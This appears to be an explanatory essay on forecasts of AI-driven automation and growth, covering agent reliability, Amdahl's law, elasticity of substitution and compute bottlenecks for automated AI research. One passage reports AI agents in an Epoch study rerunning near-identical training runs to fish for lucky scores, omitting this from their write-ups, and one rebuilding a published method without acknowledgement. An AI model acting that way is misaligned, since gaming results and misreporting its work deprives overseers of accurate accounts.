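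Waymo began service before its cars could drive everywhere, starting with mapped streets in a few places and staff ready to advise the cars remotely. An employer can similarly hand over only the third of tasks on which an agent succeeds every time. This lets useful service start sooner, but it expands gradually because every new city or type of task needs its own testing.

A twenty-year lag is too long to assume for most office work, where failures in testing do far less harm than a car crash. The pace also varies between fields. METR extended its method to other kinds of work, including driving, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. The comparison with cars is most useful for work where a single mistake is very harmful and hard to undo, such as approving large payments or prescribing drugs.

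### Retries, second checks and human error

People who expect fast automation reply that an agent can attempt a task more than once. If an agent succeeds half the time and an automatic test recognises success, six independent attempts produce at least one success 98% of the time. But METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that attempts are far from independent. If an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, six attempts raise its success rate only from 50% to 66%, because retrying doesn't help with tasks it can't do.

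Agents can also check one another's work. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. But two copies of the same model tend to miss the same errors. If half of the errors the first copy misses are ones that no copy can catch, and the second copy catches 90% of the rest, 5.5% of all errors get past both. Hong's test at Epoch is a reason for concern, because the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. Using models from different companies, or checks that don't rely on a model's opinion, such as running the code, should make the checkers less likely to miss the same errors.

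Being able to undo mistakes reduces the harm they do, but not how often they happen. Software teams keep every earlier version of their code, so they can reverse a bad change in minutes. Reversing a mistake helps only if someone notices it before other people have acted on it. A company that publishes a false statement can correct its own records, but that won't undo the trades investors have already made based on the statement.

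Agents can be less reliable when their work can be verified. If a computer can check a proof, an agent that gets it wrong can just try again, so one that succeeds once in a hundred tries may still be worth using. But the test has to cover everything that matters, and in METR's 2025 trial, agents' code often worked but still needed finishing. METR's November update found a similar divide. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

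Humans make mistakes too, so an agent should be judged by how much more often it fails than the person it replaces. If the accountant above gets 2% of filings wrong at the same cost per error, the agent's failure rate after checking can be as high as 2.3% instead of 0.3%. METR's contractors succeeded on only about half of the tasks that took around an hour and a half, but they still succeeded on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. With a constant hourly failure rate, they would have succeeded on less than 1% of those (Ord's essay gives about 6%, which is an arithmetic slip). This may be because people are better at recovering from their mistakes, although Ord points out that a mixture of stronger and weaker contractors would produce the same pattern.

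Human errors also differ from person to person, whereas thousands of firms may use the same model and share its flaws. Suppose that 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance of a serious error each year. If the errors are independent, about ten firms will have one in a typical year, and an insurer can plan for that. If the errors all come from one flaw in a shared model, no firm will have one in about 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 will have one in the remaining year. The average loss is the same, but few insurers could pay 1,000 claims at once.

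Similarly, agents that share software can overwhelm the people who supervise them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The staff couldn't keep up with so many requests at once, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A few people can supervise many agents only if the agents don't all need help at the same time.

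## Calculating how much one slow step limits the whole

When people have to check what AI agents do, the checking limits how much faster the whole job gets done. Suppose a report takes ten hours, nine for a consultant to write it and one for a manager to check it. If an AI writes it 100 times as fast, the writing takes about five minutes, but the manager still needs an hour, so the whole job gets done only about 9.2 times as fast.

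Computer scientists call the formula behind this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In the example, p is 0.9 and s is 100. An AI that wrote the report instantly would still make the job only 10 times as fast. Cutting the check to half an hour would help more, making the job about 17 times as fast even with the slower AI.

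The formula assumes that every job needs a fixed amount of each step. In an economy, however, people can often use more of what is cheap and less of what is scarce. For example, a hospital short of nurses can buy monitors that let each nurse watch more patients. Economists therefore use a more general equation that includes a number for how easily one input can replace another.

### The elasticity of substitution

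With two inputs, AI labour and human labour, the equation is

Y = (a × M^ρ + (1 − a) × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, M is AI labour and H is human labour, each measured as a multiple of its starting level, so all three begin at 1. The weight a is the share of costs that initially goes to AI's part of the work. The elasticity of substitution is σ, so when AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour, firms use about σ% more of it per hour of human labour. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution production function because σ doesn't depend on how much of each input firms use.

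Now hold human labour at 1 and let AI labour grow. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so M^ρ shrinks towards zero. Only the human term is left, and output can never exceed (1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ)). If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so M^ρ grows without limit and output grows with it. At exactly 1 the equation becomes Y = M^a × H^(1 − a), which has no limit either. If AI's part of the work starts at 90% of costs, output grows by these multiples:

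| Elasticity (σ) | 100 times the AI labour | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 39 | 351 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 63 | 3,981 | No limit |
| 2 | 83 | 8,118 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the equation is the same as the speed-up formula, apart from notation. At 0.75, output still has a limit, but it is a thousand times the starting level, so a bottleneck can exist and hardly matter.

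The choice of elasticity also affects estimates for a single laboratory. Kwa estimated a 2.8-fold gain in an Anthropic researcher's output, assuming an elasticity of 1 between coding and the rest of the job. An elasticity of 0.5 would have given a 1.8-fold gain.

### Why plentiful inputs lose their value

If the elasticity is below 1, the price of an input that becomes plentiful falls faster than its use grows, so its share of spending shrinks. The economist William Baumol noticed this pattern in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became much more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while services that improved slowly took up a larger share. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

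Computing is the best evidence for their side. Charles Jones, one of the three, points out in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that a person at an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000.

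Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so at that elasticity an unlimited supply of everything software does today would raise GDP by just under 1%. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

These two examples leave out what displaced workers would do next. If AI did all cognitive work, tens of millions of people would be free to do something else.

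### Moving workers to the slow step

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how much output grows if displaced workers move to the tasks that still need people. They assume that all tasks are alike and that AI supplies unlimited labour for all but a fraction f of them. If everyone moves into the remaining tasks, each task gets 1/f times as many workers. Output is then 1/f times what it would be if the displaced workers stayed idle, and the total gain is a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

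| Tasks that still need people | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive if world output rises by more than 30% in a year. A hundredfold gain would meet that definition if it took less than about 17 years.

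The gains in the table are upper limits because computing power is limited and displaced workers need time to change occupations. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computers in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), lets users assume either that displaced workers move to other work immediately or that they never do. Its developers call the first assumption relatively aggressive and the second extremely conservative, and they haven't yet modelled anything in between.

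### How quickly the slow share shrinks

Workers can move to the slow step only once, but the step itself can keep shrinking as AI learns to do more of it. Jones and Tonetti's main simulations include both effects. When the split of income between capital and labour is steady, their equations imply that income per person grows each year by roughly

0.5% + x/(1 − σ)

where 0.5% is their assumption about how fast people get better at their work, and x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30% a year would need machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year. At 0.5 it would need about 15%. Even economists who take bottlenecks very seriously would therefore get explosive growth from their own model if they assumed automation as fast as that in *AI 2027*.

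In the first simulation, automation continues at its historical pace, with machines initially taking on 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, and growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, and they initially take on 4% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, automating half of the remaining tasks would take 17 years. Growth passes 6% after ten years and approaches 10% after twenty. Income becomes infinite in just under forty years, meaning the equations break down, because nothing in them stops growth from accelerating. The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, which didn't happen, so the number of years between events matters more than the calendar dates.

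The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor quotes 13% growth in 2040 for the faster simulation but expects at least 30%, because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints. Judging by the equation above, the assumed pace of automation matters at least as much. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the effect of each automated task by 40%, whereas estimates of x could easily differ by a factor of ten.

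Both sides expect most of the growth to come late. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if machines took over the same number of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast at the end, because the last tasks hold everything else back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth will not speed up much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, his term for essential tasks that limit the rest. Both sides would therefore predict modest growth in the first years of automation, so observing it can't settle which is right.

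If some essential tasks always need people, those tasks limit how much automation can raise output. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, automating the rest multiplies output by about 3.6 in their simplest calculation, and growth then falls to the rate at which people improve.

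But people may find ways around such tasks. Coey (2025) argues that inventors have strong incentives to find substitutes for what a slow sector makes when another sector becomes very productive. Baumol's example of work that could not speed up was a string quartet, and most people now hear quartets on recordings. Coey admits that code can't replace a house. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates work that growth depends on from work that growth doesn't require. In its model, AI eventually does all of the first kind. People may keep some of the second, which might include live theatre, without holding back the rest of the economy.

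### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, used a simpler method and reached a much lower figure. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), he estimates that AI will meaningfully affect only 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within a decade and will save about 14% on those. Total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, would then rise by about 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.06% a year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his estimate that GDP will rise by 1.1% to 1.6% over the same period. His paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, argues that even the 0.66% could be too high.

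The result is small because both inputs are small. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 25%. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel redid the estimate in 2024 with different data choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times as much. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online essay, goes through the ways the paper allows AI to raise productivity and disputes the paper's conclusion.

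Acemoglu's 4.6% now looks too low. It rested on evidence about models from 2023 and earlier, which could do far less than current ones. American workers already say AI saves them 2.2% of their working hours. If they are right and use that time productively, the gain would already exceed the total he predicted over ten years.

### Workers that an economy can build

The strongest reason to expect explosive growth is that an economy can build more AI workers as it needs them, which it can't do with people. If machines could do all essential work, including making machines, then doubling the number of machines would double output, and the extra output would pay for more machines. Human labour prevents this today, because a country that doubles its factories still has the same number of people to run them.

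Aghion and colleagues show mathematically that if machines do all the work of producing goods, growth keeps accelerating for as long as technology improves. If machines also do all research, income can become infinite in a finite time, provided new ideas don't become too much harder to find. AI might be a better fisherman, they write, but "it would not change what is in the pond". Physical laws also set limits. A power plant can't exceed the efficiency that thermodynamics allows, however intelligent its designer.

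Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could be explosive even without better technology, if AI workers are cheap enough. They estimate that the computer hardware needed to match one human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, the economy would grow by 30% a year if it invested a fifth of its output in machines and AI workers, an ordinary saving rate for a rich country.

The result depends heavily on the $15,000 price. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, which is within the range of expert estimates, the economy would have to invest everything it produces. The $15,000 also doesn't include a body. If every AI worker needed an industrial robot, at the roughly $100,000 they mention, the required investment would rise from 20% of output to about 83%. Falling prices would reduce the required investment. Computing hardware was halving in price about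 every two and a half years when they wrote, and mass production should make robots cheaper, though how fast factories could build more of them is a separate question.

*GATE* combines this loop with bottlenecks. Investment buys computing power, which automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment. The elasticity between tasks is always below 1. Growth can still take off because the model assumes that AI will eventually do every task. No human step is then left to limit output.

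The results depend heavily on that assumption, so *GATE* is more useful for comparing scenarios than for forecasting. The model treats physical and cognitive tasks alike and allows for no new ones. It also assumes that an all-knowing planner makes every investment, though users can make the planner uncertain, which slows things down. The model leaves out any effect of AI on research outside computing, which makes its projections more conservative in that respect.

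Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warned against putting much confidence in that figure.

### The numbers nobody knows well

Economists have measured the elasticity many times, but always between labour and capital in past economies. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of such studies with an average of 0.3, and others that found up to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti argue that all of these are too high for the elasticity between tasks, because they include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. If 10% of tasks still need people and workers move freely, an elasticity of 0.3 gives a 27-fold gain, while 0.87 gives a gain of about 50 million-fold. The second figure is not credible, because it applies an estimate far outside the conditions in which it was measured.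 Using 0.3 for an economy with unlimited AI labour has the same problem.

Estimates of the share of tasks that will still need people are mostly guesswork. Erdil and Besiroglu say they have no good information about it, and that nothing in their argument rules out 25% or more. Surveys of what AI can do now are of limited help, because the answer depends on the last tasks to be automated.

The pace of automation is easier to observe, but even its past pace is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". They then estimated that, across American business, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. When they halved the rate of automation implied by ChatGPT's answers, that minimum fell to 0.1 percentage points.

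## Checking whether computing power limits automated AI research

The fast scenarios depend above all on automating AI research, where experiments may be the bottleneck. Engineers choose a neural network's structure, data and training procedure, then train it to find out what it can do. Many promising ideas make no difference, and some help a small network but not a large one. Researchers therefore need computing power to test their ideas, and having more researchers doesn't increase the supply of chips.

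Automated researchers also need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between the computing power used to run experiments, run AI researchers, and train new models, and warns that a shortage of any of the three could slow progress. A company with a million automated researchers would have to divide its chips among all three uses, so each extra researcher would leave a little less computing power for experiments.

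### Small experiments and near-frontier ones

Laboratories usually test a new method at several increasing sizes. A near-frontier experiment is close in size to the largest training runs, using, for example, 1% of a laboratory's computing power.

Suppose a laboratory has a third as much computing power for research as it uses to train its largest model. It could run about 33 experiments that each use one hundredth of the computing power of that training run, or about 33,000 that each use one hundred-thousandth. A million automated researchers would have one small experiment for every 30 researchers, or one large experiment for every 30,000.

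Better algorithms let a laboratory run more small experiments. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. But it will also use the method to make its largest model more capable, and an experiment at one hundredth of that model's size will need as much computing power as before. So better algorithms don't let the laboratory run more near-frontier experiments. Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models.

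### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. An elasticity below 1 would mean that a shortage of chips limits what extra researchers can achieve. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and compared changes in each company's mix of staff and chips with changes in what the two cost.

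Computing became far cheaper relative to wages in those years. The laboratories bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their costs, as one would expect if chips and people can easily replace each other. This version gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. If this estimate is right, many automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by designing and choosing their experiments better.

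Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. The largest training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. Wages still fell as a share of costs, which suggests that the laboratories could not replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

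The two estimates differ because they are based on different definitions of the input to research. Random error doesn't explain the difference, since the first estimate stays above 1 and the second stays below it even with the wider of the two error margins that Whitfill and Wu give.

Neither version has good enough data to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training did. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Applying it throughout amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They also inferred many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. The first version depends less on the doubtful ratio, but allowing for the size of training runs changed the result, which should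 not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

The choice between them matters a great deal for a "software-driven" acceleration, in which AI improves algorithms faster and faster without new chips. If the elasticity is below 1, this acceleration can continue without limit only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the acceleration can happen as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

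*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates from three areas of AI research where ideas were not getting harder to find fast enough to prevent one. But it calls the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they have to.

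### Davidson's reply to Epoch AI

Epoch AI based the objection on American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. It argued that an elasticity this low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold, although it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. Tom Davidson of Forethought responded in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

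The table below shows why a small difference in elasticity matters. It gives the pace of algorithmic progress, as a multiple of its starting pace, when AI increases research labour but the stock of chips stays the same. Labour and computing power start with equal weight. The figures for unlimited labour come from Davidson's note, and the others follow from the same equation.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
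|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

*AI 2027* puts the progress multiplier at 50 in September 2027, which on these assumptions would require an elasticity of at least 0.85. At the manufacturing figure, the multiplier could not rise above about 6, however many researchers were added. But with only ten times the labour, the multipliers in most rows are close together, so it is hard to tell from the early stages of automation where the limit is.

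Davidson thinks the elasticity in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than most estimates for the rest of the economy. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or more. Most also cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms find ways of working that use more of whatever has become plentiful, and the elasticity looks closer to 1. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise this way in days or weeks.

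Factory statistics also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best employee rather than its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the factory statistics don't cover such differences in ability at all.

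Davidson also finds the limits implied by low elasticities implausible. With an elasticity of 0.5, trillions of superintelligent researchers could at most double the pace. Davidson thinks they could do far better by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and improving every part of the software. This is an intuition about hypothetical researchers, but such a low limit is hard to believe. The limits also depend on the starting mix of chips and researchers, since a laboratory with many chips and few good researchers would gain more from extra labour than the table shows.

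The argument about near-frontier experiments has better evidence. Davidson notes that over the previous ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell considerably, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero, since in that case more researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments. The fall also casts doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number of these experiments stayed constant, although they counted experiments within each company and Davidson counted them for the whole world.

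The history doesn't show that researchers could keep compensating if their numbers grew a thousandfold and the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson expects limited computing power to have little effect in the early stages of a software-driven acceleration but thinks it could well stop a later one. Although his is the best-known reply to the objection, he gives only a 10–40% chance that better algorithms will produce gains worth at least 100,000 times as much training computing power in less than a year and without new hardware.

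In a later exchange with a reader, an Epoch AI writer said the useful question was how much of a bottleneck computing power will be, since agreeing that it will be one settles little. The two sides are therefore arguing about a number between roughly 0.7 and 1 that nobody has measured well.

### What agents did with their own research budgets

All these calculations assume that automated researchers are at least as good as people. Two groups tested that assumption in 2026 by giving AI agents research questions and the means to run experiments.

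*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method makes a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on the human method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

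Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol would have scored 35% if Epoch had ignored how much its method slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. When the models got stuck, both repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own.

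By the time Epoch finished the study, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and Epoch reports that Fable 5 didn't either, even when given the paper's full text. So the models had trouble carrying out good research even when they didn't have to come up with the idea.

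In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions that have no single score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and a separate allowance for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

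The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Their own automated reviewers found many of the flaws that people later found and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

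Lack of computing power doesn't explain these failures. The agents in the main experiment finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, and Epoch's agents used part of their chip time to chase lucky results. Poor judgement currently seems to limit agents before a shortage of chips does.

But poor judgement makes a shortage of chips worse. The laboratory with 33 large experiments gets about three successes if one in ten of a researcher's ideas works, but probably none if only one in a hundred does. An AI with excellent judgement would therefore get much more out of the same chips, as Davidson expects. A million copies of a mediocre AI would mostly use them to test ideas that fail.

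Both tests are small, and the models are no longer the best available. The reviewers in the second test also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that being known for one side of this debate could affect how they do the research. They brought in collaborators with other views and released the reviews so that others can check them. Bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the scores were low and the test was repeated with a second model, but two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail.

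METR found the same contrast in newer models in its November tests. Kinniment and colleagues report that the models usually matched or beat the skilled people they were compared with in coding and optimisation. The models did worse at tasks requiring judgement, and Newsroom America reports that they were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Signs that research is already speeding up

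The main evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. When it included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

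*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning about them. METR itself says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

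Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' output (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve partly because laboratories use more computing power to train them, so if AI speeds up only the search for better algorithms, that search must go perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If experiments matter as much as labour, researchers must then work 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of that figure. Ideas also get harder to find as the laboratory uses up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the gain in labour must now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

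The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra assumed an elasticity of 1 and staff judge their own speed poorly. Even if the tenfold gain is real, the acceleration at Anthropic fits a limit of 6 as well as it fits no limit, because the table above gives a pace of between 2.4 and 3.2 for ten times the labour at every elasticity from 0.71 to 1. It fits a limit of 2 less well, unless the laboratory also acquired more chips for its experiments.

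Growth in the computing power used for experiments may explain some of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a laboratory whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more chips, because otherwise they can't test their extra ideas. METR ruled out growth in training computing power as the explanation, but that doesn't cover the chips that run experiments. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, which raises research labour to the power of 0.55 and research computing power to the power of 0.45. If progress in algorithms tripled with a fixed number of chips, labour would have to rise 7.4-fold. If the laboratory also doubled its research chips, labour would have to rise only 4.2-fold.

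Tadepalli estimates that AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration, while METR guesses about 80%. Tadepalli's estimate is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on a published count of its chips. If the estimate is right, the acceleration partly supports the objection, because it happened while computing power, the supposed bottleneck, was growing.

Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR measured the recent doubling in pace against a period that began in March 2024, so it is in addition to the earlier speed-up. But a new training method can evidently double the pace without AI doing much of the research, so a faster pace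 alone doesn't show that AI is responsible. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up isn't independent evidence, because it starts from METR's figures.

### Handing over tasks and speeding up progress

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its software, according to company figures reported in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese review of research on self-improving AI. People still set the goals, tests and budgets. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data on automating its own research. Todd forecasts that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

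Narayanan responds to this kind of forecast by arguing that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, and that even automating the whole process wouldn't necessarily speed up progress. Kapoor and Narayanan base the second point on Amdahl's law. They say computing power and data from real-world experiments could be bottlenecks, and that others may appear only once research gets faster.

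Speeding up individual tasks can speed up overall progress by much less. *My picture of the present in AI* starts from an estimate that AI made engineers at a leading laboratory 1.6 times as fast, and concludes that overall progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain was smaller because engineering was only part of the researchers' work, which also needed experiments, and because better algorithms were only part of what improved the models.

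A trend in the share of work that AI does can therefore mislead. Epoch AI has begun to break AI research down into more than sixty tasks and rate each from 0 to 5 for how far AI can automate it. These ratings are more informative than the share of code that AI writes because they would show if, for example, the rating for choosing what to study had stayed near zero while the others had risen.

Narayanan's argument is right about tasks and processes, but it doesn't show that progress stays slow. METR measured how fast models were improving, not how many tasks staff had handed over, and found that the rate had risen. Some research also consists mostly of steps a computer can score. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* describes how an agent from the start-up Weco spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, producing a version that beat one engineers had tuned for two years. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves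 expect quick gains in making existing AI systems more efficient, which would let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Agents are therefore already good at the kind of research that eases a shortage of computing power, at least for experiments below the frontier.

The objection is therefore weak against the start of an acceleration and much stronger against the later stages of *AI 2027*. Almost every estimate of the elasticity allows research to move two or three times as fast as before, and Anthropic may already have reached that pace. A 50-fold speedup would require an elasticity well above the one for manufacturing and agents with far better judgement than those in these tests showed. A forecaster who accepts the smaller speedup should still treat the 50-fold one as a separate claim, with a probability well below one half if Davidson's range is about right.

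More chips would raise the limit, but only as fast as companies can build factories and power stations. The most useful evidence about the limit would be a laboratory's record of how often methods that worked in small experiments also worked in its largest models. If small experiments have remained good predictors as the largest models have grown, a million automated researchers would have plenty of useful experiments to run on the chips they had.

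## Checking which sciences must wait for experiments in the world

Experiments on AI models run on chips, and a laboratory can buy more chips. But most sciences also have to wait for something outside a computer, and how long they wait varies enormously between fields.

| What the field must wait for | Example | Time for one test | Cost of a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Checking a proof | Seconds to days | Computing time |
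| Laboratory work | Making and measuring a new catalyst | Days to months | Materials and staff time |
| Living patients | Testing whether a drug slows a disease | Months to years | Possible harm to patients |
| Whole societies | Changing a country's pension system | Years to decades | Harm to people who never agreed to take part |

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much more research scientists could produce on the same budget if AI did every step that isn't physical. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), output would grow 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and statistics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. The simple speed-up formula would give only 2.5 times (1/0.4) for these laboratory sciences. The model's figure is presumably higher because money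 saved on non-physical work can pay for more laboratory work.

Even if every scientist used current AI, the model gives only a twofold gain in computing and a 1.4-fold gain in chemistry. These scenarios leave out much of the cost of equipment and materials, so they probably overstate the gains most in the laboratory sciences. Actual use is also disproportionately low for gathering data, which takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for 11.5% of research sessions in the Claude chat product, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

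### Mathematics as the case without a wait

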